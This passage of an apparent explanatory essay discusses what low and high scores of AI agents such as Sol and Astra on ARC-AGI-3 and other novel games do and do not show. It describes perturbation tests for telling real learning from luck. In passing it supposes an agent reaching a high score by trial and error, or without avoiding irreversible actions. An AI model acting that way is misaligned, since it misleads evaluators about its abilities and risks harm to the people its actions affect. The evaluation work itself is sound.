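Proving a conjecture also differs from playing an unfamiliar game because the statement contains everything the solver needs and the rules of logic stay fixed. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to act to get information and remember what each action revealed, so an agent that keeps losing that information gains little from being excellent at reasoning from given facts. Sol wasn't bad at new games in general, either. It won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after Sol's training data ended, though that game explains its cards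 in words.

### What to infer from a low score and a high one

Sol scored 7.8% even though it could handle novel problems in mathematics, and within weeks it had shown that it could handle them in the games too. A low score is evidence of inability only after researchers have ruled out the harness, the format of the board and bad luck as causes. After that, a low score is informative, because coping with open-ended novelty presumably includes coping with small, fair, solvable puzzles. An agent that reliably fails those with its memory intact is unlikely to be ready for harder surprises.

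A high score in a new game supports a narrower claim than readiness for open-ended novelty. Astra's result shows that it can discover the rules and goal of a small deterministic world in fewer actions than most people need. It could earn that score without deciding whether a goal was worth pursuing, abandoning a hopeless task or avoiding an action it could not undo. Kim and Kim (2026) add in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that success does not show how the agent succeeded. An agent that revises its hypothesis after a failure and one that keeps trying until something works can reach the same score.

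They propose changing one thing at a time and checking that the agent's behaviour changes to match. Renaming the chest in the cottage should not change the agent's plan. If the chest now opens only without the key, the agent should change only the part of its plan that concerns the key. They also want the agent to have the same budget of time and attempts in both versions, since a larger budget can hide a failure to learn. Singh and colleagues make a similar comparison outside games, using pairs of computer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 94.5% of the original tasks, but its success rate fell by a third when one unstated assumption stopped being true, a weakness that the original score alone would not reveal.
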